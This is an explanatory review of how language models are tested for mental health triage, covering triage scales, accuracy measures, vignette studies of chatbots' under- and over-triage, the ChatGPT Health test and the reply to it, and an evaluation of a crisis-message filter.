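# Language models in mental health triage: accuracy, workload and human oversight

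## How mental health triage works and where a language model can help

Mental health triage means sorting people by how urgently they need care and deciding which service should see them. It happens wherever people first ask for help, such as on helplines, in clinic message inboxes, in offices that read letters from family doctors, and in emergency departments. An experienced clinician usually does the sorting, often without seeing the person. Health services and researchers are now trying large language models (LLMs) for parts of this work. LLMs are trained on large amounts of text and can read and write free text and follow written instructions. These abilities are relevant to triage because clinicians work mostly from text or speech.

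Rising demand explains much of the interest in using language models for triage. NHS Digital's *Mental Health Services Monthly Statistics, Performance July 2026* (2026) reports 529,226 new referrals in England that month, about 17,000 a day, and 2.41 million people with an open referral at the end of it. These figures exclude people whose only contact is with Talking Therapies, the NHS programme for anxiety and depression. Referrals grew by roughly 6% from a year earlier, when the monthly figure was 499,830, a record at the time according to NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2025).

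The United States has a single national crisis line, 988, which takes calls, texts and chats. It has received more than 23 million contacts since it opened in July 2022, an average of about half a million a month. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) that contacts in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. The federal audit office, GAO, found a 23% rise in fiscal year 2025 in its *National Crisis and Support Hotlines*. Faster reading with a language model could cut the time an urgent case sits unread, but it would not create more appointments or counsellors.

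### What a triage clinician does

The Victorian Department of Health's *Statewide mental health triage scale* (2010) provides detailed guidelines for public services in the Australian state of Victoria. The clinician tries to establish whether the person probably has a mental health problem and whether this service should assess them further. If so, the clinician works out which team should do it and how soon, and if not, where else to send the person. Triage does not include diagnosis. It may take several phone calls to the person, relatives and other professionals, as well as a search of old records. The clinician weighs need, risk (of harm to the person, to others, or from others) and urgency before choosing a triage code.

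In one of the department's practice cases, a community elder phones about Riley, who is 17. The clinician never speaks to Riley himself. Police recently dealt with him for dangerous driving after heavy drinking. He disappears from home for days, has lost weight, and hears his dead grandmother calling him to join her. He also missed a follow-up appointment after an assessment 18 months ago. The department suggests a face-to-face response within eight hours, preferably early in that period, because the missed appointment makes it important to engage him quickly.

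*Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care* (Taylor, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2024) describes triage by referral letter in England. A family doctor writes to a specialist service, where clinicians who have not met the patient read the letter alongside any earlier notes. They then accept the patient for assessment, reject the referral, or send it to a specialist team, such as one for eating disorders or first-episode psychosis. Teams apply their thresholds inconsistently, and a referral can be passed back and forth between teams that each think the case belongs to another. Some patients get worse while they wait and end up in an emergency department.

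In the emergency department, a nurse can see the person but has only minutes to assess them, and must rank their urgency against that of patients with chest pain or broken wrists. A clinician triaging a written message may have only a few lines to go on, and must first decide whether to ring back now or later.

### The scales

Clinicians use a triage scale to record their judgement as a code, and each code has a set response. Sands, Elsom and colleagues' *UK Mental Health Triage Scale* (2017) has the same seven codes as the Victorian scale but different response deadlines.

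| Code | UK response | Victorian response | Typical case on the UK scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Emergency services at once | Emergency services at once | Overdose; possession of a weapon |
| B | Within 4 hours | Within 2 hours | Acute suicidal thoughts with a clear plan or means |
| C | Within 24 hours | Within 8 hours | Suicidal thoughts without a plan; fast-worsening psychosis |
| D | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Early psychosis; severe distress but not suicidal |
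| E | Within 4 weeks | Appointment, no fixed limit | Stable and at low risk while waiting |
| F | Referral to another provider | Referral to another provider | Another service fits the need better |
| G | Advice or information | Advice or information | A carer with a question |

In Victoria, a patient's most urgent feature determines the triage code. Someone with a first episode of psychosis (D) who is also behaving very dangerously (B) gets a B. Clinicians in doubt should err on the side of caution, and should not downgrade a case because nobody is free to see the patient. However, the Victorian Department of Health cites a study of three of the state's services in which the apparent availability of an assessment influenced clinicians' decisions. A tool that learns from past triage decisions may therefore learn how full the service was as well as how ill the patients were.

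Deadlines also vary by service. NHS England (2021) proposed that crisis services see "very urgent" cases within four hours of referral, which matches code B. But in eating disorder services, "urgent" refers to a one-week wait, according to NHS Digital's *Recording referral-based activity*. A tool's "urgent" label is therefore of little use to staff unless they know which scale it uses.

Emergency departments mostly use general triage scales. The Emergency Severity Index, common in the United States, has five levels. Level 1 patients need life-saving treatment immediately, and level 2 patients are at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. The nurse assigns levels 3, 4 and 5 largely by whether the patient will probably need several resources (such as blood tests or scans), one or none. Counting resources works better for a suspected fracture than for a suicidal patient, who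 may need no tests at all, so a suicidal patient's level depends almost entirely on whether the nurse judges the case to be high risk.

Ireland uses another general scale, the Manchester Triage System, which does not optimally prioritise mental health need, according to the Irish health service's *Post Triage Mental Health Triage Tool*. Australia has a separate guide for mental health patients, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Mental Health Triage Tool*. Its five categories run from definite danger to life to no danger to self or others.

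The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale screens only for suicide risk. Its screening version has up to six questions. The first five rise in severity from a wish to be dead, through suicidal thoughts and a possible method, to intent and a worked-out plan, and the last covers suicidal behaviour. Under a common scoring method, a yes to intent, a plan, or suicidal behaviour in the past three months means high risk. A man in a manic state who is giving away his savings could answer no to every question and still need to see someone that day.

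### Why psychiatric urgency is harder to measure

In general medicine a nurse can measure temperature or blood pressure. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with psychiatry, where urgency usually has to be judged from reported thoughts, the course of symptoms, changes in how the person functions, and their circumstances. Some people do not recognise that they are ill. Someone in a manic episode may want to discuss a grand plan, and someone with paranoia may want help with the neighbours. These requests are themselves symptoms, but recognising them as such often takes a relative's account or knowledge of what the person is normally like. Others know they are ill and hide it, perhaps because they fear admission to hospital.

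A patient's risk also changes over time. The Victorian guidelines separate long-standing risk factors, such as a history of self-harm, from those that signal current danger, such as a recent loss, a change in medication or heavier drinking. The department wants clinicians to ask, "why is this person presenting now?" Sometimes the need shows only in a pattern of repeated calls, which software that reads one message at a time cannot detect. A rating can also become outdated while the patient is in the waiting room, and the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care advises staff to consider triaging a patient again if agitation, restlessness or distress increases.

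Clinicians therefore often disagree with each other. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate 112 vignettes (short written cases invented for testing) on a four-level scale. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level 63% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.50, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People trained in one scale can agree much more when they rate that scale's own scenarios, but these results are still a reason not to treat any one clinician's rating as the truth.

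### Four jobs for a tool

In the simplest use, software reads every incoming message and flags those that may signal a crisis for the staff who work through the inbox, usually moving them to the top. If the tool misses a crisis, staff reach the message in its usual turn, as they would have without the tool. The danger grows if staff start to assume that unflagged messages can wait. A false flag takes a few minutes of a clinician's time and pushes other people down the queue.

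Sorting referrals is slower work, and its errors are harder to notice. The triage clinician sees a suggested team, ideally with the passages from the notes that support it. If the clinician accepts a wrong suggestion, the patient goes on the wrong team's list, and it may be weeks before that team sends the referral on. Taylor and colleagues did not train their tool to suggest rejection because they worried that it would learn to reject by default and so repeat an existing fault of the system.

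An intake assistant is a chatbot that questions a patient before the first appointment and passes the answers, or a summary of them, to a clinician. If the chatbot skips a question or the summary omits a remark about pills, the clinician can still catch it in the appointment. But if the service also uses the summary to decide how soon to see the patient, the appointment may come too late for the clinician to catch the omission. A patient may also type something alarming at night, when no staff are reading.

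Finally, a tool can recommend an urgency level. The clinician sees something like "code C, within 24 hours", perhaps with reasons, and makes the decision. A mistake affects the patient only if the clinician follows the recommendation. That protection is weaker than it looks because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against one's own judgement or the evidence.

### How an LLM does these jobs

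Keyword filters came before language models. Someone writes a list of words such as "suicide" and "overdose", and the software marks any message that contains one. The filter will catch "I've taken an overdose", but it will also mark "my uncle's overdose in 1998 still upsets me" and miss "you won't have to worry about me after Friday".

A classifier is software that only assigns a label or score, such as "crisis" or "not crisis". Developers train older classifiers on many past messages that clinicians have labelled, and the software learns which words and phrases tend to go with each label. It then scores each new message, and the service chooses the score above which messages are flagged. This can work well, but each classifier does only one task. Adapting it to a new scale or kind of message generally means collecting new labels and training it again.

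An LLM can start triaging from instructions alone. In the main test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) described the task as psychiatric triage and defined four levels, from routine follow-up to immediate emergency assessment. It required each chatbot to return one level, a rationale, a summary of the risks, a next step and a confidence rating. To get UK codes instead, a user could paste in the UK scale without retraining the model.

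Developers can improve on bare instructions without changing the model itself. They can put worked examples in the prompt, such as a handful of messages with the correct code beside each. They can also add a search step that finds the relevant passages of a local protocol and inserts them in the prompt, so that the model works from the service's own rules rather than from what it learned in training.

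Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model by adjusting its internal settings on many examples of the task. Taylor and colleagues did this with records from one NHS trust, Oxford Health, partly because NHS mental health notes read differently from the public text that models learn from. Earlier systems tended to extract specific items first, such as drug names, but theirs used the raw notes to match each patient to one of five specialist teams. It was also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so a trust could keep confidential notes on its own machines. The system is a classifier built from a language model, and many newer tools also combine the two.

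A service that uses a classifier's score can lower the cut-off if it is missing too many urgent cases. An LLM is more flexible, but if it returns a code, there is no cut-off to adjust, and its stated confidence is a poor substitute. In the chatbot test, 95.6% of confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency the chatbots underrated.

### The measures

Suppose a clinician carefully reads 100 messages and judges 10 to be urgent. Testers use the clinician's judgements as reference labels, the answers they score a tool against. Some studies use a later event instead, such as a hospital admission. The tool flags 26 of the messages.

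| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Tool does not flag | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the tool flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The 2 it misses are under-triaged, meaning the tool rated them as less urgent than they are. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that the tool does not flag, here 72 of 90, also 80%. The other 18 are over-triaged, meaning the tool rated them as more urgent than they are.

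Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly urgent. Here it is 8 of 26, or 31%, so a nurse reviewing the flagged cases sees about two false alarms for each truly urgent one. The share of flagged cases that are false alarms rises with a lower base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly urgent (10% here).

Accuracy is a poor measure when urgent cases are rare. This tool is right on 80 messages out of 100, but a tool that never flagged anything would be right on 90. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. With 10 urgent cases and 26 flags, chance alone would produce agreement on about 69.2 messages, so this tool's kappa is (80 − 69.2) / (100 − 69.2), or 0.35, compared with 0 for the tool that never flags anything.

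For tools that give a score, AUC is the chance that a random urgent case scores higher than a random non-urgent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table holds 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the urgent message had the higher score in 810 of them. AUC combines performance at every possible cut-off, so a tool with an excellent AUC can still miss many urgent cases at the cut-off a service uses.

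When a triage scale has several levels, testers need to decide what counts as a miss. Weilnhammer and colleagues counted any emergency that a chatbot placed at a lower level, even one level lower, as emergency under-triage. They also scored the chatbots against clinicians' ratings, accepting either answer in the 48 of 112 cases where clinicians had split between two neighbouring levels.

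## Tests on written cases

Vignettes are the easiest way to test a triage tool. No patient is at risk, every model can answer the same cases, and the testers decide the correct answers in advance. The scores depend heavily on how the testers choose those answers, which cases they include and how they word the question.

In 2026, Weilnhammer and colleagues ran the most detailed psychiatric test so far, on 15 general-purpose chatbots. The chatbots were answering imaginary members of the public, but their task, reading one account and returning one of four urgency codes, was close to what a tool for triage clinicians would do.

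### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

Two consultant psychiatrists on the team listed nine kinds of problem, such as suicidality, primary psychosis and eating disorders, and nine kinds of risk, such as self-harm, violence, self-neglect and financial ruin. They picked 28 combinations of problem and risk that could plausibly be anything from routine to an emergency. For each combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote four cases, one per urgency level. A second run of the same model reviewed every draft and sent weak ones back for rewriting. One of the psychiatrists then checked all 112 cases and rejected none.

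The levels run from A to D, with D the most urgent, the reverse of the UK and Victorian codes. A means self-care or an existing appointment, B means assessment within a week, C within 24 to 48 hours, and D immediately. GPT-5.4 wrote each case to fit a level, and that level served as the reference label in the main analysis.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote each case as a message that a patient or relative might type, in lay language but with every fact relevant to urgency. The median message was 564 words long. About a quarter were written as if by someone other than the patient, often because the patient was too confused or unwell to write. The team collected 1,674 usable answers from the 15 chatbots.

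The 50 clinicians who rated the same cases provide a second, imperfect reference. The team recruited them online and checked their medical licences, but recorded a specialty for only 12, of whom one was a psychiatrist. The raters spent under two minutes on each case. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.50, and experienced triage nurses might well agree more often. At least three-quarters of the raters chose the same level on 62 cases. Of these, 29 were emergencies and only 6 were at level B, so the raters seldom agreed that someone could wait a few days but not longer than a week.

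Disagreement this large limits what any accuracy score can show. Two clinicians matched each other about 63% of the time, so a tool that answered as a typical clinician does would match another clinician only about that often. The chatbots matched individual clinicians 58% of the time, which is not far below the rate between clinicians, but nearly all their errors were in the same direction.

The chatbots did well on emergencies, rating 392 of 415 emergency trials (94%) as D and the other 23 as C. The miss rate was 5.5%, with a wide 95% confidence interval (1.8% to 15.9%) because the 415 trials reuse the same 28 cases. On the cases that clinicians agreed were emergencies, the miss rate was 8.1%. Seven chatbots missed none, while two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, accounted for 14 of the 23 misses.

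The misses were also concentrated in certain cases. Seven of the 15 chatbots under-triaged a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days, was disorganised from lack of sleep and could not stay safe without supervision. Five under-triaged a patient with advanced dementia who had become delirious, was wandering and was refusing food, fluids and critical medication. The chatbots' written rationales usually described the patient's deterioration accurately, but justified the lower triage level by the absence of a suicidal plan or violence. This suggests that the chatbots treat suicidal intent and violence as the standard signs of an emergency and give too little weight to a person's inability to look after themselves. Services for older people would often see patients who are in danger because they cannot look after themselves.

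Accuracy fell below the emergency level. It was 52% at C, 46% at A and 20% at B, where four chatbots got all 28 cases wrong. Of the 786 errors in the whole test, 763 were too urgent, and about 95% were off by a single level. Overall accuracy ranged from 42% for GPT-4o to 72% for Grok-4. Some of the errors come from the labels, since clinicians also rated cases as more urgent than labelled. They reached a clear verdict on 11 of the cases that GPT-5.4 had written as level B, and rated 5 of them C. Scoring against the clinicians on the cases with a clear verdict cut over-triage from 36% to 23%, but accuracy was still lowest at level B.

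### Good ranking, badly placed cut-offs

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots largely put the cases in the right order of severity, and that most of their errors came from where they drew the lines between levels. They compared each chatbot's ranking of the cases with the reference ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of cases and 0 when they are unrelated. Every chatbot scored between 0.79 and 0.87, but they drew the lines in different places, and their accuracy varied from 42% to 72%.

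The team tested this by relabelling the answers. For each chatbot, they searched for the rule that would convert its four codes into the four reference levels with the fewest errors, without changing their order. Such a rule might change the chatbot's "C" to a B and leave its "D" alone. Relabelling could help GPT-4o, which rated all 28 B cases too urgent and got only 10 of the 28 C cases right. If it rated most of the B cases as C, changing every C to a B would correct most of the B cases and lose only the 10 correct C answers.

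A rule chosen to fit one set of answers will always perform well on those answers, so the team tested the rules on new ones. They had GPT-5.4 write new messages from the same cases, collected the chatbots' answers, and applied the rules unchanged. Mean accuracy rose from 51% to 68%. None of the 13 chatbots still available became worse at catching emergencies, even though the search for rules had not required that.

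Relabelling is the closest equivalent to an adjustable cut-off for an LLM that returns a code, and a service could fit a relabelling rule on its own labelled cases. However, the new messages described the same patients, so the result does not show that a rule would work on patients the team had not used to fit it. Relabelling also can merge two codes but cannot split one. The chatbots rated 200 of the 420 C trials as emergencies (D), and no rule that keeps true emergencies at D can correct those ratings.

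The chatbots stated high confidence in their answers to every emergency they missed, so a service could not catch these errors by sending only low-confidence answers to a senior clinician. When the team sent the same message three times and took the majority answer, the share of emergencies caught rose only from 94.3% to 94.9%. All three answers agreed in 91% of the sets.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more (a correlation of −0.73). Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that the general lean towards urgency comes from training text full of stories of deterioration, or from safety training that rewards caution. Newer versions were not reliably better. Accuracy rose by 25 points from the older to the newer Gemini Pro model, but fell by 5 points for Claude Sonnet.

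The team lists several limits. The cases were synthetic, and LLM-written messages probably vary less than real people's writing. Each chatbot saw one complete message and could not ask questions. The team used programming interfaces rather than the consumer apps, which add their own hidden instructions and safety filters. The team did not measure what users would do with the advice.

The team has ties to Microsoft, which makes the Copilot and Copilot Health assistants. Two team members are Microsoft employees who own the company's stock, and the lead author is a contractor there. Microsoft paid for the clinician ratings as part of its product development, while a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the simulation study. None of the 15 chatbots was a Microsoft product, but Microsoft competes with several of the firms whose models the team tested. The team has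 promised to release the cases, answers and code on publication, so others will be able to rescore the answers.

### Smaller comparisons with clinicians and patients

An early psychiatric study had more favourable results. In *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage* (2025), Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues tested three GPT-4 models in August and September 2024 on 22 vignettes that imitated calls from carers of young people in crisis. ChatGPT drafted the vignettes and clinicians edited them. Two nurse practitioners rated the same cases for risk, urgency and need for admission.

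Kappa between the models and the nurse practitioners was 0.77 for admission, 0.78 for risk and 0.76 for urgency. The models recommended admission four times when the nurse practitioners did not, and never the reverse. These kappas are not comparable with the 0.50 among the 50 clinicians, because Thotapalli and colleagues used scales with two or three levels and a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. They also dropped a vignette because the clinicians reviewing it disagreed too much. That is understandable in a small test set, but triage clinicians would most want help with ambiguous cases. With so few cases and two raters, the study mainly shows that even 2024 models gave sensible answers to clear scenarios and leaned towards caution.

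Suicide risk appears to be harder for language models to assess than other risks. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, built vignettes from the survey answers of 180 people who had lived through suicidality or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet identified the type of risk accurately and agreed substantially with the severity ratings, but did worse on suicidality than on the other two. The participants rated severity by looking back on their own experience, so these results do not measure agreement with clinicians.

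Comparisons with experts have produced different results. Vowels and colleagues cite a vignette study by Elyoseph and Levkovich in which ChatGPT rated suicide severity lower than health professionals did, whereas Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, cite work in which GPT-4 matched mental health professionals. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots' willingness to answer questions about suicide was in line with clinicians' risk ratings at the lowest and highest levels of risk but not at intermediate levels. This is consistent with their own finding that intermediate levels are the most difficult.

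### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had put 960 queries to it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios across general medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the resulting 60 vignettes in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and sex, adding or omitting an obstacle to care (such as lack of insurance), and adding or omitting a remark that played the symptoms down or up.

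Three physicians set the reference labels from published guidelines and reached a kappa of 0.90. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and for the other half the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time advising a visit to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. It also advised seeing a doctor in 65% of the cases that could be managed at home. Patient race and sex had no significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule out a meaningful difference.

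The remarks, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", tested for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to something said early on. In the borderline cases, the advice changed from its baseline 13% of the time with such a remark and 3% without. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, but only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 changes that followed a remark stayed within the levels the physicians accepted. The effect was not significant in the clear-cut cases. Mental health triage often depends on what relatives report, so the experiment would be worth repeating on psychiatric cases.

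The finding most relevant to mental health concerned the "Help is available" banner, which links to the 988 crisis line and appears below the model's answer. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also listed normal blood results. The model gave the same urgency advice in all 32 responses, whether or not the banner appeared.

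The team then added five more suicidal vignettes, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 in total. It was also more reliable for less dangerous cases. A patient with daily suicidal thoughts but no method in mind triggered it in 23 of 32 responses, according to the published *Peer Review File*, while only one of the six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind triggered it at all. Clinical messages and referral letters often contain normal test results, so a crisis flag that disappears when a normal result is added would be a serious fault in a clinician's tool as well.

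### The reply, and why the two tests disagree

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that the 52% came largely from the test's format. The prompt required the model to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first. They tested five newer models on 17 scenarios of their own, both in that exam format and as ordinary patient messages with free-text answers. Accuracy was 64% in the exam format and 70% with the ordinary messages.

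Their most striking result comes from a single asthma case. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats.

The reply shows that format can matter a lot, but it does not establish that format caused the original result. The team never tested ChatGPT Health because they could not get access to it in Australia. Two LLMs graded the free-text answers, and both were also among the models being tested. When the team ran the original study's prompts, which also required a letter as the answer, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 32 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 16. The pattern was reversed in the team's own asthma case, so something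 in the wording of each case must matter as well as the format.

The two sides also disagree about what the test implies for real use. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their clean, complete vignettes make the product look better than it would in practice, because real users leave things out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a model can also ask questions in a real conversation, so it could do better or worse than in the test. Neither group has data on real conversations, so the reply seems right on this point.

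The results look almost like mirror images of the 15-chatbot study. The ChatGPT Health figures below cover only cases with one correct level.

| Level | Weilnhammer and colleagues | Accuracy | Ramaswamy and colleagues | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Self-care or existing appointment | 46% | Monitor at home | 35% |
| B | Within a week | 20% | See a doctor within weeks | 93% |
| C | Within 24–48 hours | 52% | Within 24–48 hours | 77% |
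| D | Immediately | 94% | Emergency department now | 48% |

Most of the gap on emergencies probably comes from the choice of cases. The 64 emergency responses in the ChatGPT Health test covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. One reviewer objected in the *Peer Review File* that the 16 variations barely changed the answers, so the study did not really contain 960 separate tests. The team also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including those would lower the miss rate to 17%. The psychiatric study's results depend just as much on its cases. With only the severe panic and delirium cases, the chatbots would have missed 12 of 30 emergencies, or 40%.

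In both studies, models did well on classic emergencies but badly on developing ones, and their errors were similar. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because he was "still speaking in full sentences". The psychiatric chatbots discounted a collapse because there was no suicidal plan.

Results for a model may not carry over to a product built on it, so a service has to test the product it intends to buy. ChatGPT Health ran on a small version of GPT-5 with added instructions from OpenAI. When Weilnhammer and colleagues called GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 directly, neither model missed any of the 28 psychiatric emergencies. They also note that OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the ChatGPT Health cases.

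Format explains less of the difference than the reply suggests, because the psychiatric test also required the chatbots to answer with a letter. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the letters and definitions and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots caught 96% of emergencies, about the same as before. Accuracy across all levels rose from 53% to 59% and was still lowest for level B.

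The remaining difference again comes largely from cut-offs. Where the physicians accepted either C or D, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent C 73% of the time, so it seems to have a high threshold for an emergency, while most of the 15 chatbots have a low one. The definition of level B also differs. "Within a week" is a narrower target than "within weeks" because it falls between a routine appointment one or two weeks away and a 48-hour deadline, so a model that leans even slightly towards urgency will overshoot it.

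### Newer models outside psychiatry

Two studies from October 2026 used more recent models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave 50 vignettes in Chinese to each of six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, three times. The prompts contained only the patient's message, and two urologists sorted the free-text answers into emergency department, outpatient visit or home. Overall accuracy was 89%. The models caught between 93% and 100% of emergencies and rarely sent other patients to the emergency department, but they often confused an outpatient visit with staying at home. The urologists judged 3.1% of the 900 answers dangerous, for example because they could delay care.

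Much of the improvement over earlier studies may come from an easier task, with only three levels and one specialty. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a test on 39,375 real emergency department records in which the best of seven models reached about 62%. Newer models still miss emergencies in some tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

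Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, tested 23 models on a task closer to how mental health services sort referrals. The models read 20 invented letters from family doctors and assigned each one of five waiting times, from one day to a year. Four rheumatologists had first rated the letters independently. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.60, and all four chose the same category for only half of the letters, so clinicians disagree about urgency in physical medicine too. The best models matched the rheumatologists' consensus on 18 of 20 letters, although either of two answers counted as correct for 8 of them.

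Roberts ran every test twice, once with a short prompt and once with a longer one that explained each category's purpose and named typical conditions. With the short prompt, larger and more expensive models did better. With the longer one, the weaker models caught up and neither size nor price predicted accuracy, though some models still under-triaged.

This supports the view that models need to be given a service's own thresholds between triage categories. But copying the prompt into mental health would be risky, because it instructs the model to ignore the psychological and social impact of the illness, which is much of what a psychiatric triage clinician weighs. It also ties categories to diagnoses, and the same psychiatric diagnosis can be routine one month and an emergency the next. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave their chatbots definitions of the levels but no worked examples, so their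 study does not show whether examples would fix the crowding at level B.

### What invented cases cannot show

The writer of a vignette has already done much of the triage by knowing which facts matter and including them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues make this criticism of the ChatGPT Health test, and it applies more strongly to the psychiatric study, whose messages had to contain every fact that the urgency level depended on. A real message may leave out pills, a missed appointment or a previous suicide attempt, and a clinician has to notice what is missing and call back. None of the 15 chatbots had the chance to do that, and the invented patients had no reason to hide anything.

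Invented patients also have no later outcomes, such as an admission or an overdose, that could expose a triage error. A tool's decisions can only be checked against a physician's opinion, a guideline or the answer given by the model that wrote the case. If clinicians tend to underrate some kind of danger, a tool that makes the same mistake will score well.

Vignette sets also contain a much higher share of emergencies than an inbox does, which makes false alarms hard to predict. A quarter of the psychiatric cases were emergencies. The accuracy and error figures in that study imply that the chatbots rated about 225 of the 1,259 non-emergency trials (18%) as emergencies, so about 64% of their emergency ratings were right. If 2 in 100 messages were emergencies and the error rates stayed the same, the chatbots would correctly flag about 19 emergencies in 1,000 messages and raise about 175 false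 alarms, so about one alarm in ten would be right. The actual share of correct alarms could be a good deal higher, because most of the false alarms were for people who needed help within 48 hours, and an inbox holds many more routine messages than messages of that kind. Measuring it would require running the tool on real messages.

Urgency codes are also only part of what a tool gives the clinician. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two patient-facing emergency triage tools on accuracy, communication with patients and the quality of their summaries for clinicians. It found trade-offs that a single score would not have shown. It recommends large automated tests early on to find broad accuracy and under-triage problems, then simulated conversations and review by clinicians as a tool gets closer to use.

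## Tests on patient messages and helpline calls

In these tests, a tool classifies whether a message, an intake answer or a call transcript signals a crisis. Some tools also identify the kind of crisis, such as self-harm or psychosis. The task is closer to flagging messages in an inbox than to choosing an urgency code, and much of the text comes from real people.

Real messages don't come with a correct answer, so researchers need another source for the reference label. In most studies, clinicians or research staff label the text afterwards, knowing nothing else about the person. On a helpline, the operator records the caller's risk during the call. Some researchers use the patient's own answer to a questionnaire, and one team had a language model label most of its data. None of these labels is based on what happened to the person later, and predicting a suicide attempt from hospital notes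 is a separate task.

### Invented messages

Verily, a US health technology company, has built an LLM filter that first decides whether a message signals a crisis and then sorts crises into eight types. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the filter on 1,800 messages written by language models. Half were crisis messages, with 100 for each type and 100 that mixed types. The other half dealt with matters such as appointments, insurance and diet. More than half of all the messages contained spelling, grammar or punctuation errors, and some used slang such as "unalive".

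Two clinicians labelled each message as crisis or non-crisis and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). The filter missed 9 of the 900 crises and raised 7 false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. It did slightly worse at identifying the type of crisis.

| Crisis type | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Violence towards others | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Abuse | 98.5% | 99.0% |
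| Psychosis | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Neglect | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Suicide | 94.4% | 99.0% |
| Substance misuse | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Self-harm | 93.9% | 99.6% |
| Eating disorder behaviour | 88.0% | 99.8% |

The lowest sensitivity in the abstract, 91.7%, covers only messages that the filter had flagged as crises. Labelling a crisis as the wrong type usually does less harm than missing it, because a clinician still sees the message. The counts imply that five of the nine missed crises concerned eating disorders, three suicide and one neglect.

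These messages were probably much easier to classify than real ones. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, as in "I want to kill myself". The non-crisis messages were mostly routine health questions, so the filter rarely had to tell a crisis from ordinary unhappiness, which is the hard part of reading a mental health inbox. The clinicians' near-perfect agreement also suggests that the cases were easy, since clinicians agreed far less on the psychiatric vignettes. Verily funded the work and employed both clinicians who labelled the messages.

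Nelson and colleagues also tried the filter on 794 messages, half of them crises, from the suicide and self-harm material in a dataset that the chipmaker NVIDIA had published for training safety filters. Sensitivity was still 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%, with 56 false alarms among 397 non-crisis messages. The team projected that if 2% of messages were crises, 72% of flags would be right on the invented messages, but only 12% on the NVIDIA messages. They describe the NVIDIA messages as human data, but also say that none of the messages in the study came from real users.

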